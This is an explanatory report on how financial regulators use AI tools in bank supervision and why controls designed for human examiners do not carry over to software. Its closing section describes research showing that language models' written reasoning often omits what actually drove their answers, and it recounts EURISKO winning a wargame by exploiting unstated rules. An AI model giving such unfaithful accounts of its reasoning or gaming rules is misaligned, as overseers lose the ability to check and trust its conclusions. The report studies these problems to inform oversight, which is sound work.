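# How Financial Regulators Should Oversee Their Own AI Tools, and Why Rules for Human Examiners Are Not Enough

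## What do financial regulators decide, and which parts of that work does AI now do?

Financial regulators are public authorities that license banks, brokers, fund managers and exchanges, check whether these firms obey the law and could survive losses, and press or order them to change when they fall short. The regulator may be the central bank or a separate agency, depending on the country. Much of the work is done by examiners, who read a firm's reports and files, question its managers and write down what they think is wrong. Regulators have also built up supervisory technology, or suptech, which consists of data and software tools, some of them AI, that they use to oversee firms.

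The United States divides financial regulation among several agencies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charters and supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve supervises bank holding companies and the state-chartered banks that join its system, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises the other insured state banks. The National Credit Union Administration (NCUA) oversees credit unions, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the securities markets. The agencies' work is labour-intensive. The OCC (2026) reports 3,138 employees, 66% of them bank examiners.

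The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's largest banks, of which there are 110 according to InfoCom's *Η ΕΚΤ καλεί τις τράπεζες να ενισχύσουν την κυβερνοανθεκτικότητά τους* (2026), a Greek press report. Each bank has a Joint Supervisory Team made up of staff from the ECB and the national authorities.

### One bank through the cycle

A US national bank with $5 billion in assets, for example, must by law file a quarterly Call Report, a standard set of figures on its balance sheet and income. A bank that files late or inaccurately can face a fine. Agency staff look for values that seem wrong and ask the bank to explain or correct them.

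Next the OCC decides what to examine. The law requires a full on-site examination at least every 12 months for a bank of this size, and at least every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. The agency has wide discretion over how many examiners to send and which loan portfolios or systems they review. This choice of scope determines which problems anyone is likely to find, but it usually gives the bank nothing to contest because it contains no criticism.

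The examiners then ask for documents, which the bank must provide by law. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, includes figures from Federal Reserve officials on their own examinations. They typically collect from 100 to over 1,000 documents for one bank, and a single document can exceed 100 pages.

Suppose the examiners conclude that the bank has weak controls over its commercial property lending. They write a supervisory finding, which describes a problem the bank must correct. US banking agencies call this a "matter requiring attention". It is not a legal order, but banks comply because the same examiners will return, an open finding can lower their rating, and the agency can take formal action. What should qualify as a finding is in dispute. In October 2025, the OCC and FDIC proposed to define "unsafe or unsound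 practice" and revise the framework for matters requiring attention so that supervision focuses on material financial risks, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

The examination also produces a supervisory rating. For US banks, the rating is called CAMELS. It grades capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and adds an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5. The grade is nominally an opinion, but under other rules a poor grade raises the bank's deposit insurance premium, can block a merger or new branches, and brings examiners back sooner.

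If the bank still does not fix its lending controls, the OCC can seek a private written commitment from the board or use its formal powers under section 8 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act. Those powers include cease-and-desist orders, fines and the removal of executives. Final orders are generally public, and courts can enforce them. Legal compulsion is therefore strongest at the start of the cycle, when the bank must report and hand over files, and at the end, when the OCC can issue orders, while in between the OCC relies mostly on pressure.

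The euro area cycle is similar but ends more formally. The ECB reviews each large bank every year and closes the review with a decision that can impose a binding extra capital requirement and may come with non-binding capital guidance. The ECB also presses banks through letters that are not orders, though few banks would treat them as optional. On 7 July 2026, for example, Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the banks under direct ECB supervision about cyberattacks that new AI models make easier, and set 31 October as the date for an action plan. Mondaq's legal briefing *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats* (2026) treats the plan as a requirement, but in the ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), a paper for euro area finance ministers, the banks "were asked" for it. According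 to InfoCom, the ECB planned no penalties for non-compliance but could compare the plans across banks and intervene where it found gaps.

Securities regulators work somewhat differently. The SEC also examines firms and sends them deficiency letters, but many of its enforcement cases begin with a tip or a suspicious pattern of trades, and the target may be an individual.

Nearly all of the bank material is secret. US law restricts both the agency and the bank from disclosing confidential supervisory information, which includes examination reports, findings and ratings. A bank can show these to its own lawyers and auditors, but ordinarily not to investors or journalists. EU law imposes a similar duty of professional secrecy on the ECB and national authorities. One reason for the secrecy is that a leaked bad rating could start a run on the bank. As a result of these restrictions, almost everything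 the public knows about AI in this work comes from agency inventories, audits and speeches rather than from the cases themselves.

### What the tools contribute to a decision

Regulators use AI tools at almost every step of this cycle. A tool's output is a better guide to its importance than the technique behind it. The output may be a document, a warning, a forecast, a suggested course of action, a draft, or an action already taken.

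Retrieving text is the most modest of these. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory 2025* includes a Bank Examiner Search Engine, in service since 3 June 2025, that returns the requested documents "in original unaltered form". The examiner still reads the source, but won't see a relevant document if the search fails to return it. A second Federal Reserve tool, still in development, searches by meaning and is meant to find documents that a keyword search alone would miss. The ECB's Athena and Agora are also mainly retrieval tools. Athena helps staff search and sort the text of supervisory documents, and Agora pools supervisory data in a common store that they can query.

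Other tools flag outliers. The NCUA uses AI to predict what each item in a credit union's Call Report should be, and flags items that fall outside the predicted range. NCUA officials told GAO that staff then ask the credit union to check those items and correct them if necessary. A false alarm takes some of the credit union's clerical time. The SEC uses a similar approach to flag possible insider trading, where the stakes are much higher. Subject experts review the flagged trades and decide whether to investigate further. In India, a pilot in the digital credit market used language analysis to identify harmful unregulated lending apps, which were then put on a watch list.

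Regulators also use AI to make predictions, which nobody can check at the time they are made. The NCUA uses AI in stress tests to estimate how larger credit unions' finances would hold up under various economic conditions. If the analysis predicts that a credit union will fall below its minimum capital ratio, examiners weigh the prediction with other information before they act. The Federal Reserve has a model that estimates the likelihood of an "adverse outcome" at a bank and sorts banks into high, moderate and low risk tiers for review. The Federal Reserve still lists the model as a pilot, with a start date of October 2019.

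A prediction becomes a recommendation once the agency ties a response to it. The Federal Reserve has used a risk model for community banks since October 2023, and the model's stated purpose is to tier the banks by risk "and to tailor examination intensity". It influences the choice of what to examine, which is the step in the cycle above that leaves the bank with nothing to contest. In a smaller example, the Federal Reserve checks data that firms submit with a tool that proposes messages about data quality based on similar past messages, suggesting to staff both a concern and how to word it.

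Drafting tools produce text that an official may edit and send. The Federal Reserve reports that staff use chatbots for first drafts of documents and briefings, and Gerig's slides on the SEC's data work list AI summaries of public comment letters on proposed rules. Summarizing takes judgment, because an official who relies on the summary won't see the points the tool leaves out.

Finally, acting means that the tool itself takes a step that affects someone. Clear examples from supervision are scarce. The nearest is in *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion*, a paper from CGAP, a research partnership based at the World Bank. Australia's securities regulator uses AI to spot illegal or misleading online promotions, "triggering takedowns and alerts", though the paper does not specify whether an official approves each takedown. *AI-Powered SupTech for Financial Inclusion* also reports that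 authorities in emerging economies are moving towards plans for AI agents, which carry out a series of steps without a person directing each one, in tasks such as complaint analysis and compliance assessment. No tool in the Federal Reserve's supervision division has an action of this kind among its listed outputs.

These categories are ordered by how much judgement happens before a person looks, which is a poor guide to harm. A search tool that misses the one incriminating memo can do more damage than a chatbot that drafts a clumsy paragraph. A risk tier can matter more than either, because it may determine whether an examiner opens the files.

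### From December 2024 to late 2026

The best baseline is GAO's audit, which ran from November 2023 to May 2025 and covered seven federal regulators: the five above plus the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees derivatives. As of December 2024, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had the most activities that used AI. Officials from every regulator then using AI told GAO that staff combined AI outputs with other information, such as examination reports and financial data. They said their agencies did not let AI make decisions autonomously or rely on it as the sole source of input. All seven regulators said they were not using generative AI, the kind that writes text, for supervision or market oversight.

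These are officials' statements, which GAO checked against policies and inventories of AI uses. GAO did not describe tracing a sample of examinations to see how much AI output affected their conclusions. The OCC had not published its inventory by February 2025, so GAO relied on information from OCC officials. "Not the sole basis" is also a weak assurance, because it would be true even if examiners accepted a model's output in every case after a brief look at the balance sheet.

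The finding on generative AI was nearly out of date when GAO published it. The OCC already intended to use generative AI to help examiners find relevant passages in supervisory guidance and to assess "risk identification and monitoring in bank documents". The second task is close to an examiner's own job. The Federal Reserve was also exploring supervisory uses.

Under a 2020 statute and a budget office memorandum, M-25-21, the Federal Reserve Board must publish a list of its AI uses at least once a year. The page for its *AI Use Case Inventory* was last updated on 6 February 2026. The division that supervises banks has 21 entries, of which six are in service, six are pilots and nine are still in development or acquisition. Two of those nine would help with quality control of bank examinations by modelling a bank's performance or its ratings, with news articles among the inputs. The Board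 marks all 21 as not "high-impact", the federal category that triggers minimum risk controls.

None of the 21 is labelled "generative AI", which on its own suggests that the answer officials gave GAO still holds. But in a second, shorter list of routine uses, the Board reports between 1,001 and 5,000 licences or users for chatbots that write first drafts. It reports the same range for summarising long reports and for searching agency information. The Board does not break these figures down by division, so an outsider cannot tell how many of the users work on bank supervision, or whether any of them has asked a chatbot to draft a finding. Neither list shows any tool belonging to the twelve regional Reserve Banks, whose staff carry out most Federal Reserve examinations.

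The Federal Reserve Board's *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025) describes expanding staff use of AI in writing, coding and research. In February 2026, Governor Christopher Waller said that every employee across the Federal Reserve System could use an internal AI platform. Banking Dive reported that he also said AI use "is not optional" for staff, while humans remain accountable for decisions. Some of this use has probably reached examination work, since examiners write a great deal. The December 2024 position of no generative AI in supervision may therefore no longer hold for the Federal Reserve, although no public document shows an examiner using it for a finding or a rating.

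The SEC has moved in the same direction but has published less detail. SEC (2024), a web page last reviewed in October 2026, describes a task force created in August 2025 to speed up the use of AI across the agency, and a senior official in charge of both adoption and governance. Bloomberg Government's commentary *SEC’s Motives for AI Adoption Could Strengthen Market Oversight* suggests that AI could help investigators by clustering tips that mention the same people or linking private messages to price movements, but this forecast is not evidence of current practice.

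Both agencies now write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". The change follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, and the Federal Reserve updated its pages on 30 October. The new name is not evidence of what the tools can do, and it can cause confusion, as with the OCC's "Supervisory Framework on Bank Use of Super Intelligence" of 4 November. That framework guides examiners who review banks' AI, as PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) makes clear, but it sets no terms for the OCC's own AI.

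European supervisors are clearly moving towards using AI, but there is little detail on how. The ECB told finance ministers in November 2026 that digital tools were "an important lever" for making its supervision "more efficient, effective and risk-based". iefimerida.gr's *ΕΚΤ* (2026), a Greek press report of 28 September, says ECB supervision is starting to use AI to compare findings and supervisory measures across banks. If the report is right, this is a bigger step than document search. A tool that compares one bank's finding with hundreds of others shows the examiner what a normal finding looks like and how severe the normal response is. That could make treatment more consistent, but it could also pull unusual cases towards the average.

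Some supervisors seem to think that authorities have adopted AI faster than they have organised themselves to use it. Central Banking's news report *AI ‘toys’ must be properly embedded, supervisors say* (19 November 2026) describes authorities trying to balance agility with strong data and governance structures.

### How many authorities use AI

Outside the United States and the euro area, the evidence comes mostly from surveys, and the most quotable figures are the least reliable guide to regulators' use of AI. CGAP brings together several of these surveys, including a 2025 survey by the Cambridge SupTech Lab with Digital Transformation Solutions and a 2026 study by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance.

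| Result, as CGAP reports it | Who | What counted as use |
|---|---|---|
| 85% and 53% | Authorities in advanced and in emerging economies (Cambridge SupTech Lab, 2025) | Suptech of any kind, with or without AI |
| 30%, up from 17% in 2024 | 120 authorities in emerging economies (same survey) | Piloting AI tools, or deploying them on a limited basis |
| 18%, up from 8% in 2023 | Authorities in emerging economies (same survey series) | Generative AI |
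| 10% | Authorities in emerging economies (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) | "Advanced" AI adoption, as the authorities themselves report it |
| None | The African authorities in a World Bank survey of 27 authorities, 17 of them African (2025) | AI in core supervisory functions |

The figures in the first row, 85% for advanced economies and 53% for emerging economies, almost certainly measure the use of suptech in general, which can include a reporting portal or a dashboard with no AI in it. CGAP describes them that way in the body of its document, but its summary presents them as the shares of authorities that use *AI-powered* suptech. If 53% of authorities in emerging economies already used AI, it would be odd for only 30% to be piloting it or deploying it on a limited basis, and for only 10% to report advanced adoption. The 85% and 53% are best read as an upper limit on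 AI use in each group. CGAP gives no separate AI figure for advanced economies.

Even by the lower figures, AI use is growing quickly, but financial firms are ahead of the authorities. In the 2026 Cambridge study, 32% of financial firms in emerging economies reported advanced adoption, compared with 10% of authorities. According to the ECB, more than 90% of the banks it supervises use AI tools. This gap is a large part of the case for suptech, since an authority that reviews documents by hand will struggle to keep up with firms that use AI.

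According to the same study, 59% of authorities worldwide do not monitor AI for discrimination, exclusion or systemic bias. CGAP's wording does not make clear whether the question was about firms' AI, the authorities' own tools, or both.

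## How do regulators control the judgement of their human examiners?

Regulators had to guard against careless, inconsistent and self-interested conclusions about firms long before they had AI. Most of their controls are rules about people: who may examine a bank, what examiners may own, who reads their drafts and where they may work next. The OCC and the ECB have similar aims, but the OCC relies heavily on ethics and criminal law written for examiners, and the ECB on collective decision-making.

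### From training to discipline

An examiner who doesn't understand a bank's business can miss a serious problem or object to a harmless practice. New OCC examiners therefore spend several years working under experienced colleagues, and must pass the Uniform Commission Examination before the agency commissions them as national bank examiners. The ECB has no single equivalent licence, and relies on recruitment and on training that it shares with the national authorities.

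Limits on delegated authority prevent one person from making a decision for the whole agency. At the OCC, the examiner-in-charge runs the examination and proposes findings and ratings, but a manager in the office responsible for the bank must approve the report, and committees of senior officials review significant enforcement actions. At the ECB, no team can issue a binding decision on its own. Under Article 26 of the SSM Regulation, the 2013 law that made the ECB a bank supervisor, the Supervisory Board approves a complete draft decision, which takes effect unless the Governing Council objects by a deadline of at most ten working days. The ECB has since delegated some routine decisions to senior managers.

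Examination manuals are meant to make different examiners treat similar banks alike. The OCC has long published its Comptroller's Handbook, but it didn't release its internal manual on matters requiring attention until August 2026, according to the law firm briefing *Final OCC/FDIC Rule Provides Greater Transparency And Consistency For Supervisory And Enforcement* (Mondaq, 2026). Until then, banks received findings under a procedure they couldn't read. The ECB published its Supervisory Manual in 2018.

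The ECB also sets a numerical limit on judgement in its annual review of each bank. Under its published method, a formula turns the bank's data into a starting score for a risk, and examiners may improve that score by one notch or worsen it by two. The ECB calls this "constrained judgement". Allowing more room to worsen the score makes sense if the formula is more likely to miss weaknesses than strengths.

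Senior staff who review an examination can catch a finding that the evidence doesn't support, or a rating out of line with those of similar banks. At the OCC, the manager who approves the report does part of this review. At the ECB, specialists compare draft results across banks, and teams separate from the Joint Supervisory Team carry out on-site inspections, so the people who deal with a bank every week are not the only ones who judge it.

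Regulators rotate examiners because an examiner who has spent years with the same managers may come to see the bank as they do. The OCC has typically moved the examiner-in-charge at its largest banks after about five years, and the ECB appoints the coordinators of its Joint Supervisory Teams for three to five years. With each change, the regulator loses some knowledge of the bank.

The remaining controls concern private interests, secrecy and punishment.

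| Control | Failure it is meant to prevent | OCC | ECB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial interests and recusal | Favouring a firm for private gain | Staff, their spouses and minor children generally may not own bank shares. An examiner who accepts a loan or gift from a bank they examine commits a federal crime, with exceptions for credit cards and home loans on ordinary terms. Staff must stay out of matters that affect their own finances. | Staff may not buy shares in individual EU financial firms. They must disclose conflicts of interest and step aside. |
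| Limits on later employment | Going easy on a future employer | A senior examiner dedicated to one bank for at least two months of their last year may not take paid work from it for a year after leaving. | Article 31 of the SSM Regulation requires procedures to prevent conflicts from jobs that staff take within two years. Waiting periods depend on rank and employer. |
| Confidentiality | Leaks that start a run, or trading on a secret rating | Unauthorised disclosure can be a crime and a ground for dismissal. | The duty of professional secrecy continues after staff leave. |
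| Discipline | Rules that nobody has a reason to follow | Penalties run from reprimand to removal, under federal employment law. | Penalties run from reprimand to dismissal, under the ECB's conditions of employment. |

Most of these rules control an examiner's competence and motives. They are designed for people with careers and personal finances, which is one reason they don't fully transfer to software. An honest, well-trained examiner can comply with every rule in the table and still be wrong about a bank. Only the manuals, the review of drafts and the ECB's limit on adjustments directly address the examiner's conclusion.

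### What US examiners may criticise

In 2025 and 2026, the US agencies changed the standards that examiners apply, mostly to narrow what examiners may criticise. The OCC and FDIC published two proposals on 30 October 2025, and both are now final rules.

One defines "unsafe or unsound practice", the legal ground for many of the formal orders that the agencies can issue. Congress never defined the term. Some courts relied on a description that a banking regulator, John Horne, gave Congress in 1966, which covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2026) of 1 September, took effect on 2 November. It sets two conditions:

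- The conduct must be contrary to "generally accepted standards of prudent operation".
- It must have materially harmed the bank's financial condition or, if it continues, be likely to do so or to present a material risk of loss to the Deposit Insurance Fund.

The important change is from "possible" to "likely". The agencies had asked whether to attach a percentage to "likely", and some commenters wanted at least 51%. Others said that nobody can credibly measure the probability of future harm so precisely. The agencies kept "likely" and did not attach a number to it.

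The same rule sets a somewhat lower bar for a matter requiring attention. According to National Law Review's *OCC and FDIC Finalize Standards for Unsafe or Unsound Practices and MRAs* (2026), an examiner may issue one for imprudent conduct that "could reasonably be expected" to materially harm the bank's finances or put the insurance fund at material risk. A breach of banking or banking-related law is also enough. For anything less, the examiner can make a "supervisory observation", which the bank need not act on or present to its board.

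The bank in the earlier example had weak controls over its commercial property lending. Unless those controls break the law, its examiners must now link them to material harm that has happened or that they can reasonably expect. If they can't, they can only make an observation. Poor management doesn't count as harm in itself because, according to Mondaq, the rule defines harm by reference to every part of the CAMELS rating except management.

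Examiners still have considerable discretion. Banks asked for a list of generally accepted standards, but the agencies refused, calling such standards "a matter of examiner judgment, based on objective facts and sound reasoning". They did agree that banks need not follow what examiners consider best practice, including practices examiners identify by comparing a bank with its peers. The rule therefore sets a higher standard for examiners' reasons, but two examiners can still look at the same loan book and disagree about whether serious harm is likely.

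Opponents of the rule argued that once harm is likely, it is often too late to prevent it, and that a threshold based on likelihood would miss rare but catastrophic risks. Some also argued that bad policies and procedures are an early sign of financial trouble, but the agencies replied that this did not match their supervisory experience. Supporters complained that a high share of findings concerned non-financial risks and took up more and more of bank employees' time.

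The other final rule bans the use of reputation risk. It appeared in the Federal Register (2026) of 10 April and took effect on 9 June. The OCC and FDIC may no longer criticise or penalise a bank because an activity could damage its public image, or press it to close accounts because of a customer's political or religious views. Compliance Alliance's *Agencies Issue Final Rule to Prohibit Use of Reputation Risk by Regulators* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers such a risk "regardless of how that risk is labeled", so an examiner can't avoid the ban by calling the risk something else. The definition excludes matters clearly and directly related to the bank's financial or operational condition. The FDIC has also removed the term "reputation risk" from its examination manuals.

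The Federal Reserve did not join the OCC and FDIC's rule on unsafe or unsound practices but adopted comparable standards through guidance, according to another law firm's briefing, Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). Guidance is easier to reverse than a regulation. The Federal Reserve proposed its own rule on reputation risk in February 2026 and took comments until 27 April, according to Winthrop & Weinstine's *OCC and FDIC Codify the Prohibition on the Use of Reputation Risk* (2026).

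The CAMELS revision is not yet in force at the OCC. The Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal and state authorities agree common examination standards, proposed it in May in the Federal Register (2026). Under the existing system, examiners are to give "special consideration" to the management grade when setting the overall grade. The agencies analysed ratings from 2000 to 2025 and found that management appeared to be the most influential component, particularly in recent years.

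The proposal would have removed that instruction and generally reserved a management grade of 3 or worse for weaknesses that create material financial risk, with exceptions such as unreliable reporting or significant breaches of law. It would also have let examiners add their own evaluation factors only in exceptional circumstances, and required them to document why. Campbell (2026) reported in *Undefined 'material financial risk' in CAMELS rule draws fire* that banks, credit unions and supervisory officials objected that "material financial risk" was legally ambiguous.

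FFIEC (2026) announced the final version of the revised CAMELS rating system on 4 December and recommended that its member agencies adopt it. The revision keeps the basic structure of the old system and the emphasis on material risks. The recommendation does not itself change what examiners do. The OCC expects to issue its own proposal shortly, and its examiners will use the old system until the agency adopts a new one, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Comptroller Gould Backs FFIEC Revisions to CAMELS Rating System* (2026).

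From January 2027, the FDIC will also generally reserve matters requiring attention in consumer protection examinations for substantive violations, such as those that are systemic or have more than minimal effects on consumers or the bank. National Law Review's *FDIC Shifts Consumer Compliance Exams Toward Legal Violations and Consumer Harm* (2026) also reports that the threshold for a high-severity violation will rise from more than $10,000 in total restitution to more than $50,000.

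US examiners now have to justify a criticism more carefully, but those at community banks have more freedom over where they look for problems. From January 2026, the OCC dropped examination steps for these banks that no statute or regulation required, as FindKnowDo's *OCC Updates Exam Policies to Reduce Burdens for Community Banks* describes. Risk-tiering models also help with the choice of where to look.

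### How well the controls work

Regulators should judge AI against how examiners perform in practice, which falls well short of what the manuals describe. The best evidence on examiners' consistency comes from US state-chartered banks, many of which federal and state agencies take turns examining on a schedule fixed in advance by law. Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, in *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), used this rotation to compare the ratings that the two agencies gave the same bank. Because neither the bank nor the agency chose whose turn it was, a difference in ratings is unlikely to reflect a difference in the banks.

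Federal agencies downgraded banks almost twice as often as state agencies did. State agencies partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often when it was their turn to examine them. Banks also reported worse asset quality, higher capital ratios and lower returns on assets under federal examination, which suggests that which agency examined a bank affected how the bank measured or ran its business, as well as its grade.

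A difference alone doesn't show which side was right, but there is some evidence that the state agencies were too lenient. In states where they were more lenient relative to their federal counterparts, more banks failed and fewer repaid government assistance. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because states differ in many ways besides their supervision. The study also compared agencies rather than individual examiners, so it can't show how much two colleagues in the same office would disagree.

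Agarwal and colleagues also found that the gap was related to the weight that agencies gave to local economic conditions and, to a lesser extent, to their resources. They found no support for the idea that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. This suggests that rules about private interests would have done little to close this gap. Limits on later employment aren't necessarily useless, though, since they may be part of the reason that the problem didn't show up.

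The OCC has since published a test of one kind of examiner judgement. To support the reputation risk ban, it reported in the Federal Register that, after accounting for CAMELS ratings, its examiners' ratings of fundamental financial risks helped forecast bank failures but their reputation risk ratings did not. The two agencies also conceded that their supervision of reputation risk had been inconsistent and at times reflected "individual perspectives of agency staff rather than data-driven conclusions".

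The agencies had an interest in this result, and bank failure is a narrow test, because a rating might be useful in other ways. Even so, the OCC checked its examiners' past judgements against later outcomes, as any agency should do with a predictive model. Human judgement did not perform badly overall. The FFIEC's review of academic research, in the Federal Register, found that CAMELS ratings contain information about banks that is not readily available from their balance sheets.

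Silicon Valley Bank is the best-known case of examiners who saw problems and acted too slowly. The bank failed in March 2023, after rising interest rates cut the value of its bonds and its largely uninsured depositors fled. The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, and published that April, reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for its peers. Examiners had rated its management satisfactory for years despite repeated signs of weak risk management. They had also found faults in how it managed interest rate risk and planned to downgrade that rating, but the bank failed before they finished.

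The review attributed much of the delay to a process in which staff kept gathering evidence and seeking consensus. They spent more than seven months preparing an informal enforcement action and never delivered it. The bank's growth had also moved it to a different supervisory team, which issued its first ratings in August 2022. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof before reaching a conclusion.

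The timeline is more certain than this explanation, because the Federal Reserve was reviewing itself and Barr linked part of the problem to a policy of lighter supervision under his predecessor. Michelle Bowman, then a fellow governor and now his successor, called for an independent investigation in addition to the Fed's own review. Even if the explanation is wrong, the ordinary controls did not prevent the delay, and the layers of review that protect a bank from a rash finding can also delay a correct one.

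The OCC and FDIC cite the 2023 bank failures in the Federal Register as a reason to concentrate on material financial risks. Silicon Valley Bank partly supports their reasoning, since its fatal problems were financial and would probably have met the new test for a finding. But examiners there had already made many findings, and a higher standard of proof does not make an agency act sooner on the ones it has.

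The Federal Reserve Board, at least, also has a weak record of keeping information confidential. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (2026), published in July, evaluates how the Board deals with staff who might misuse their access, deliberately or by accident. It does not cover the regional Reserve Banks, where most examiners work, and its most detailed cases concern economic and monetary policy information rather than bank examinations. But 56% of the Board's workforce is eligible to see confidential supervisory information, and the evaluation lists bank stress test information among the material that insiders have compromised.

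The worst case involved an employee, now retired, who began passing sensitive information to Chinese security and intelligence operatives in 2017. Another case shows more clearly how the controls break down. In 2022, an employee who had announced plans to leave set off more than 8,000 data loss alerts and uploaded 45 gigabytes to an insecure cloud service in little more than a month. After information technology staff raised concerns, the activity continued, and the employee emailed files to several recipients in China. Several offices met to discuss the case, but the employee's own division decided that the work was routine, and the Board closed the matter on that basis without taking action. The division may have been right, but the Board never convened the senior group that advises on serious incidents, which includes the inspector general.

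The Federal Reserve OIG traced such failures partly to organisation. Four separate programmes handled insider risk, with no one in charge of them all. The one that protected confidential supervisory information had one full-time employee and no budget of its own. The Board had no security classification for this information, no detailed penalties for security violations and no formal procedure for treating suspected staff fairly. It also had no procedure for regularly sharing insider risk information with the Reserve Banks. Two of them later considered an employee for jobs after that person had left following the discovery of serious concerns.

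In 2016 the inspector general recommended a strategy for protecting sensitive but unclassified information, and the recommendation was still open ten years later. A contractor that the Board hired in 2024 found that the Board's academic culture led people to see warning indicators as punitive or unnecessary. The Board has accepted all nine new recommendations. It plans to have a central programme by the end of 2026, a list of its most critical assets by early 2027, and measures of whether the programme works by the end of 2027.

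## Why do those rules not work as written for AI tools?

The controls on examiners depend on facts about people. Examiners want to keep their jobs, their skills don't change overnight, they can usually say how they reached a conclusion, and two of them rarely make exactly the same mistakes. An AI tool differs on all of these points. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023), in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*, concluded that agencies will need different policies for the internal oversight of their AI than for their staff. They do not check which existing rules fail, and whether a rule fails varies a good deal between controls.

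### Discipline

The threat of punishment gives human examiners a reason to be careful, but it has no effect on software. Danielsson and Uthemann note that officials who make mistakes can face retraining, dismissal or even prosecution. Writing for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025) at the London School of Economics, they say that penalties, reputational damage and bonus clawbacks "mean nothing" to algorithms. They were discussing banks' AI, but the point applies equally to regulators' AI.

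An agency can still retrain or withdraw a faulty tool to correct a mistake, but the prospect of this doesn't change how the tool behaves beforehand. Withdrawing a tool can also be harder than dismissing an examiner. The OCC can remove one of its roughly 2,000 examiners and carry on, but withdrawing a tool that all of them use would disrupt every examination at once. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that authorities could come to depend so heavily on an AI system that they would not dare to turn it off. No tool in the Federal Reserve's published inventory looks that hard to replace, though a search or drafting tool could gradually become so without anyone deciding that it should.

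Discipline therefore has to apply to people, such as the official who chose the tool, the staff who tested it or the examiner who relied on it. But blame is harder to assign when many people contributed to the error. According to the Systemic Risk Centre article, when a bank's AI causes harm, responsibility might lie with the bank, the supplier, individual executives or the model's developers, and the systems leave a limited audit trail. A regulator has the same problem with its own tools, and penalties are a weak deterrent when they probably won't reach anyone in particular.

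### Commissioning

An OCC examiner passes the Uniform Commission Examination once. The agency then trusts that person to examine banks and products the test never covered, because someone who can analyse one loan book can usually analyse another, and people tend to use common sense to handle what any test leaves out.

Danielsson and Uthemann give an example of what can go wrong when software follows rules written for people. In the 1980s, an AI program called EURISKO beat its human competitors at a naval wargame by sinking its own slowest ships, which kept the rest of the fleet manoeuvrable. Nobody had told it not to, because a human admiral would not need to be told. The organisers changed the rules after each of its three wins, then asked its creator to stay away.

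Modern language models have absorbed far more general knowledge than EURISKO, so this kind of failure is probably less common. Testing is still difficult, because a good score on past examinations is evidence about banks like those in the test, while the failures that matter most are rare and often unlike earlier ones. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a crisis database in which a typical developed country has a systemic crisis in one year out of 43. They also expect people to trust AI on harder tasks, where it has no record, because it did well on easy ones.

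Software also changes in ways that examiners don't. Kurshan, Balch and Byrd (2025) argue in *The Agentic Regulator* that the model risk rules for financial firms assume a static algorithm, stable data and one-time validation, and that generative AI breaks these assumptions. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed until the supplier replaces it, so the paper's description of such models as learning continuously overstates the problem for most tools that a regulator would use. But replacement is still a problem, because a tool that an agency validated in January may run on a different model by June under the same product name. CGAP also warns that models can deteriorate over time. This can happen without any update if banks' business changes and no longer resembles the data used to build the model.

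The rules themselves can also change, and an AI tool may keep applying the old ones. A tool trained on OCC findings from before the US reforms of 2025 and 2026 would have learned from many criticisms that examiners may no longer make, including some based on reputation risk. Examiners can read the new rules and stop making those criticisms, but someone has to remove or outweigh the tool's old examples and then check whether the old standard still influences its output. The reforms make Danielsson and Uthemann's view look optimistic. They expected routine supervision to suit AI because the rulebook stays much the same over the period in which an agency makes its decisions, and because AI could quickly adopt any changes.

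### Written reasons

When an examiner writes down the reasons for a finding, a manager can check the finding and learn something about the examiner's judgement. Danielsson and Uthemann point out that if a bank challenges a human decision, the official can explain the logic and the authority can separately explain the guidelines it gave them. With an AI system, they say, the two explanations can't be separated, and the system may not be able to explain itself at all. Language models can now produce fluent reasons for almost any conclusion, but those reasons may not reflect what led to it.

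Many recent models write out a "chain of thought", a series of intermediate steps, before they answer. Researchers call it faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. In one common test, a researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint towards a particular option. If the answer changes and the written reasoning never mentions the hint, the reasoning has left out the cause of the change. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes early experiments in which suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the options influenced models' answers without a corresponding change in their stated reasons. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models mentioned their reliance on hints less than 20% of the time, according to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026).

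Other tests tamper with the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes experiments that cut the chain short, added mistakes to it or paraphrased it. If the answer stays the same after someone inserts a serious mistake, the model probably wasn't relying on that step. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets out three conditions for faithful reasoning:

- The written steps are sufficient to determine the answer.
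- They capture everything in the prompt that is relevant to the answer.
- Changing them changes the answer.

A model's reasoning can meet the first condition but fail the third if the model gets its answer directly from the prompt and the steps are a rationalisation that happens to match.

Some results are better. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models without reasoning training, although the comparison used only one kind of hint on one benchmark. Larger models also tend to be more faithful, according to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, but are still unfaithful in some contexts. Faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model, so an agency can't assume that a good result for one tool applies to another.

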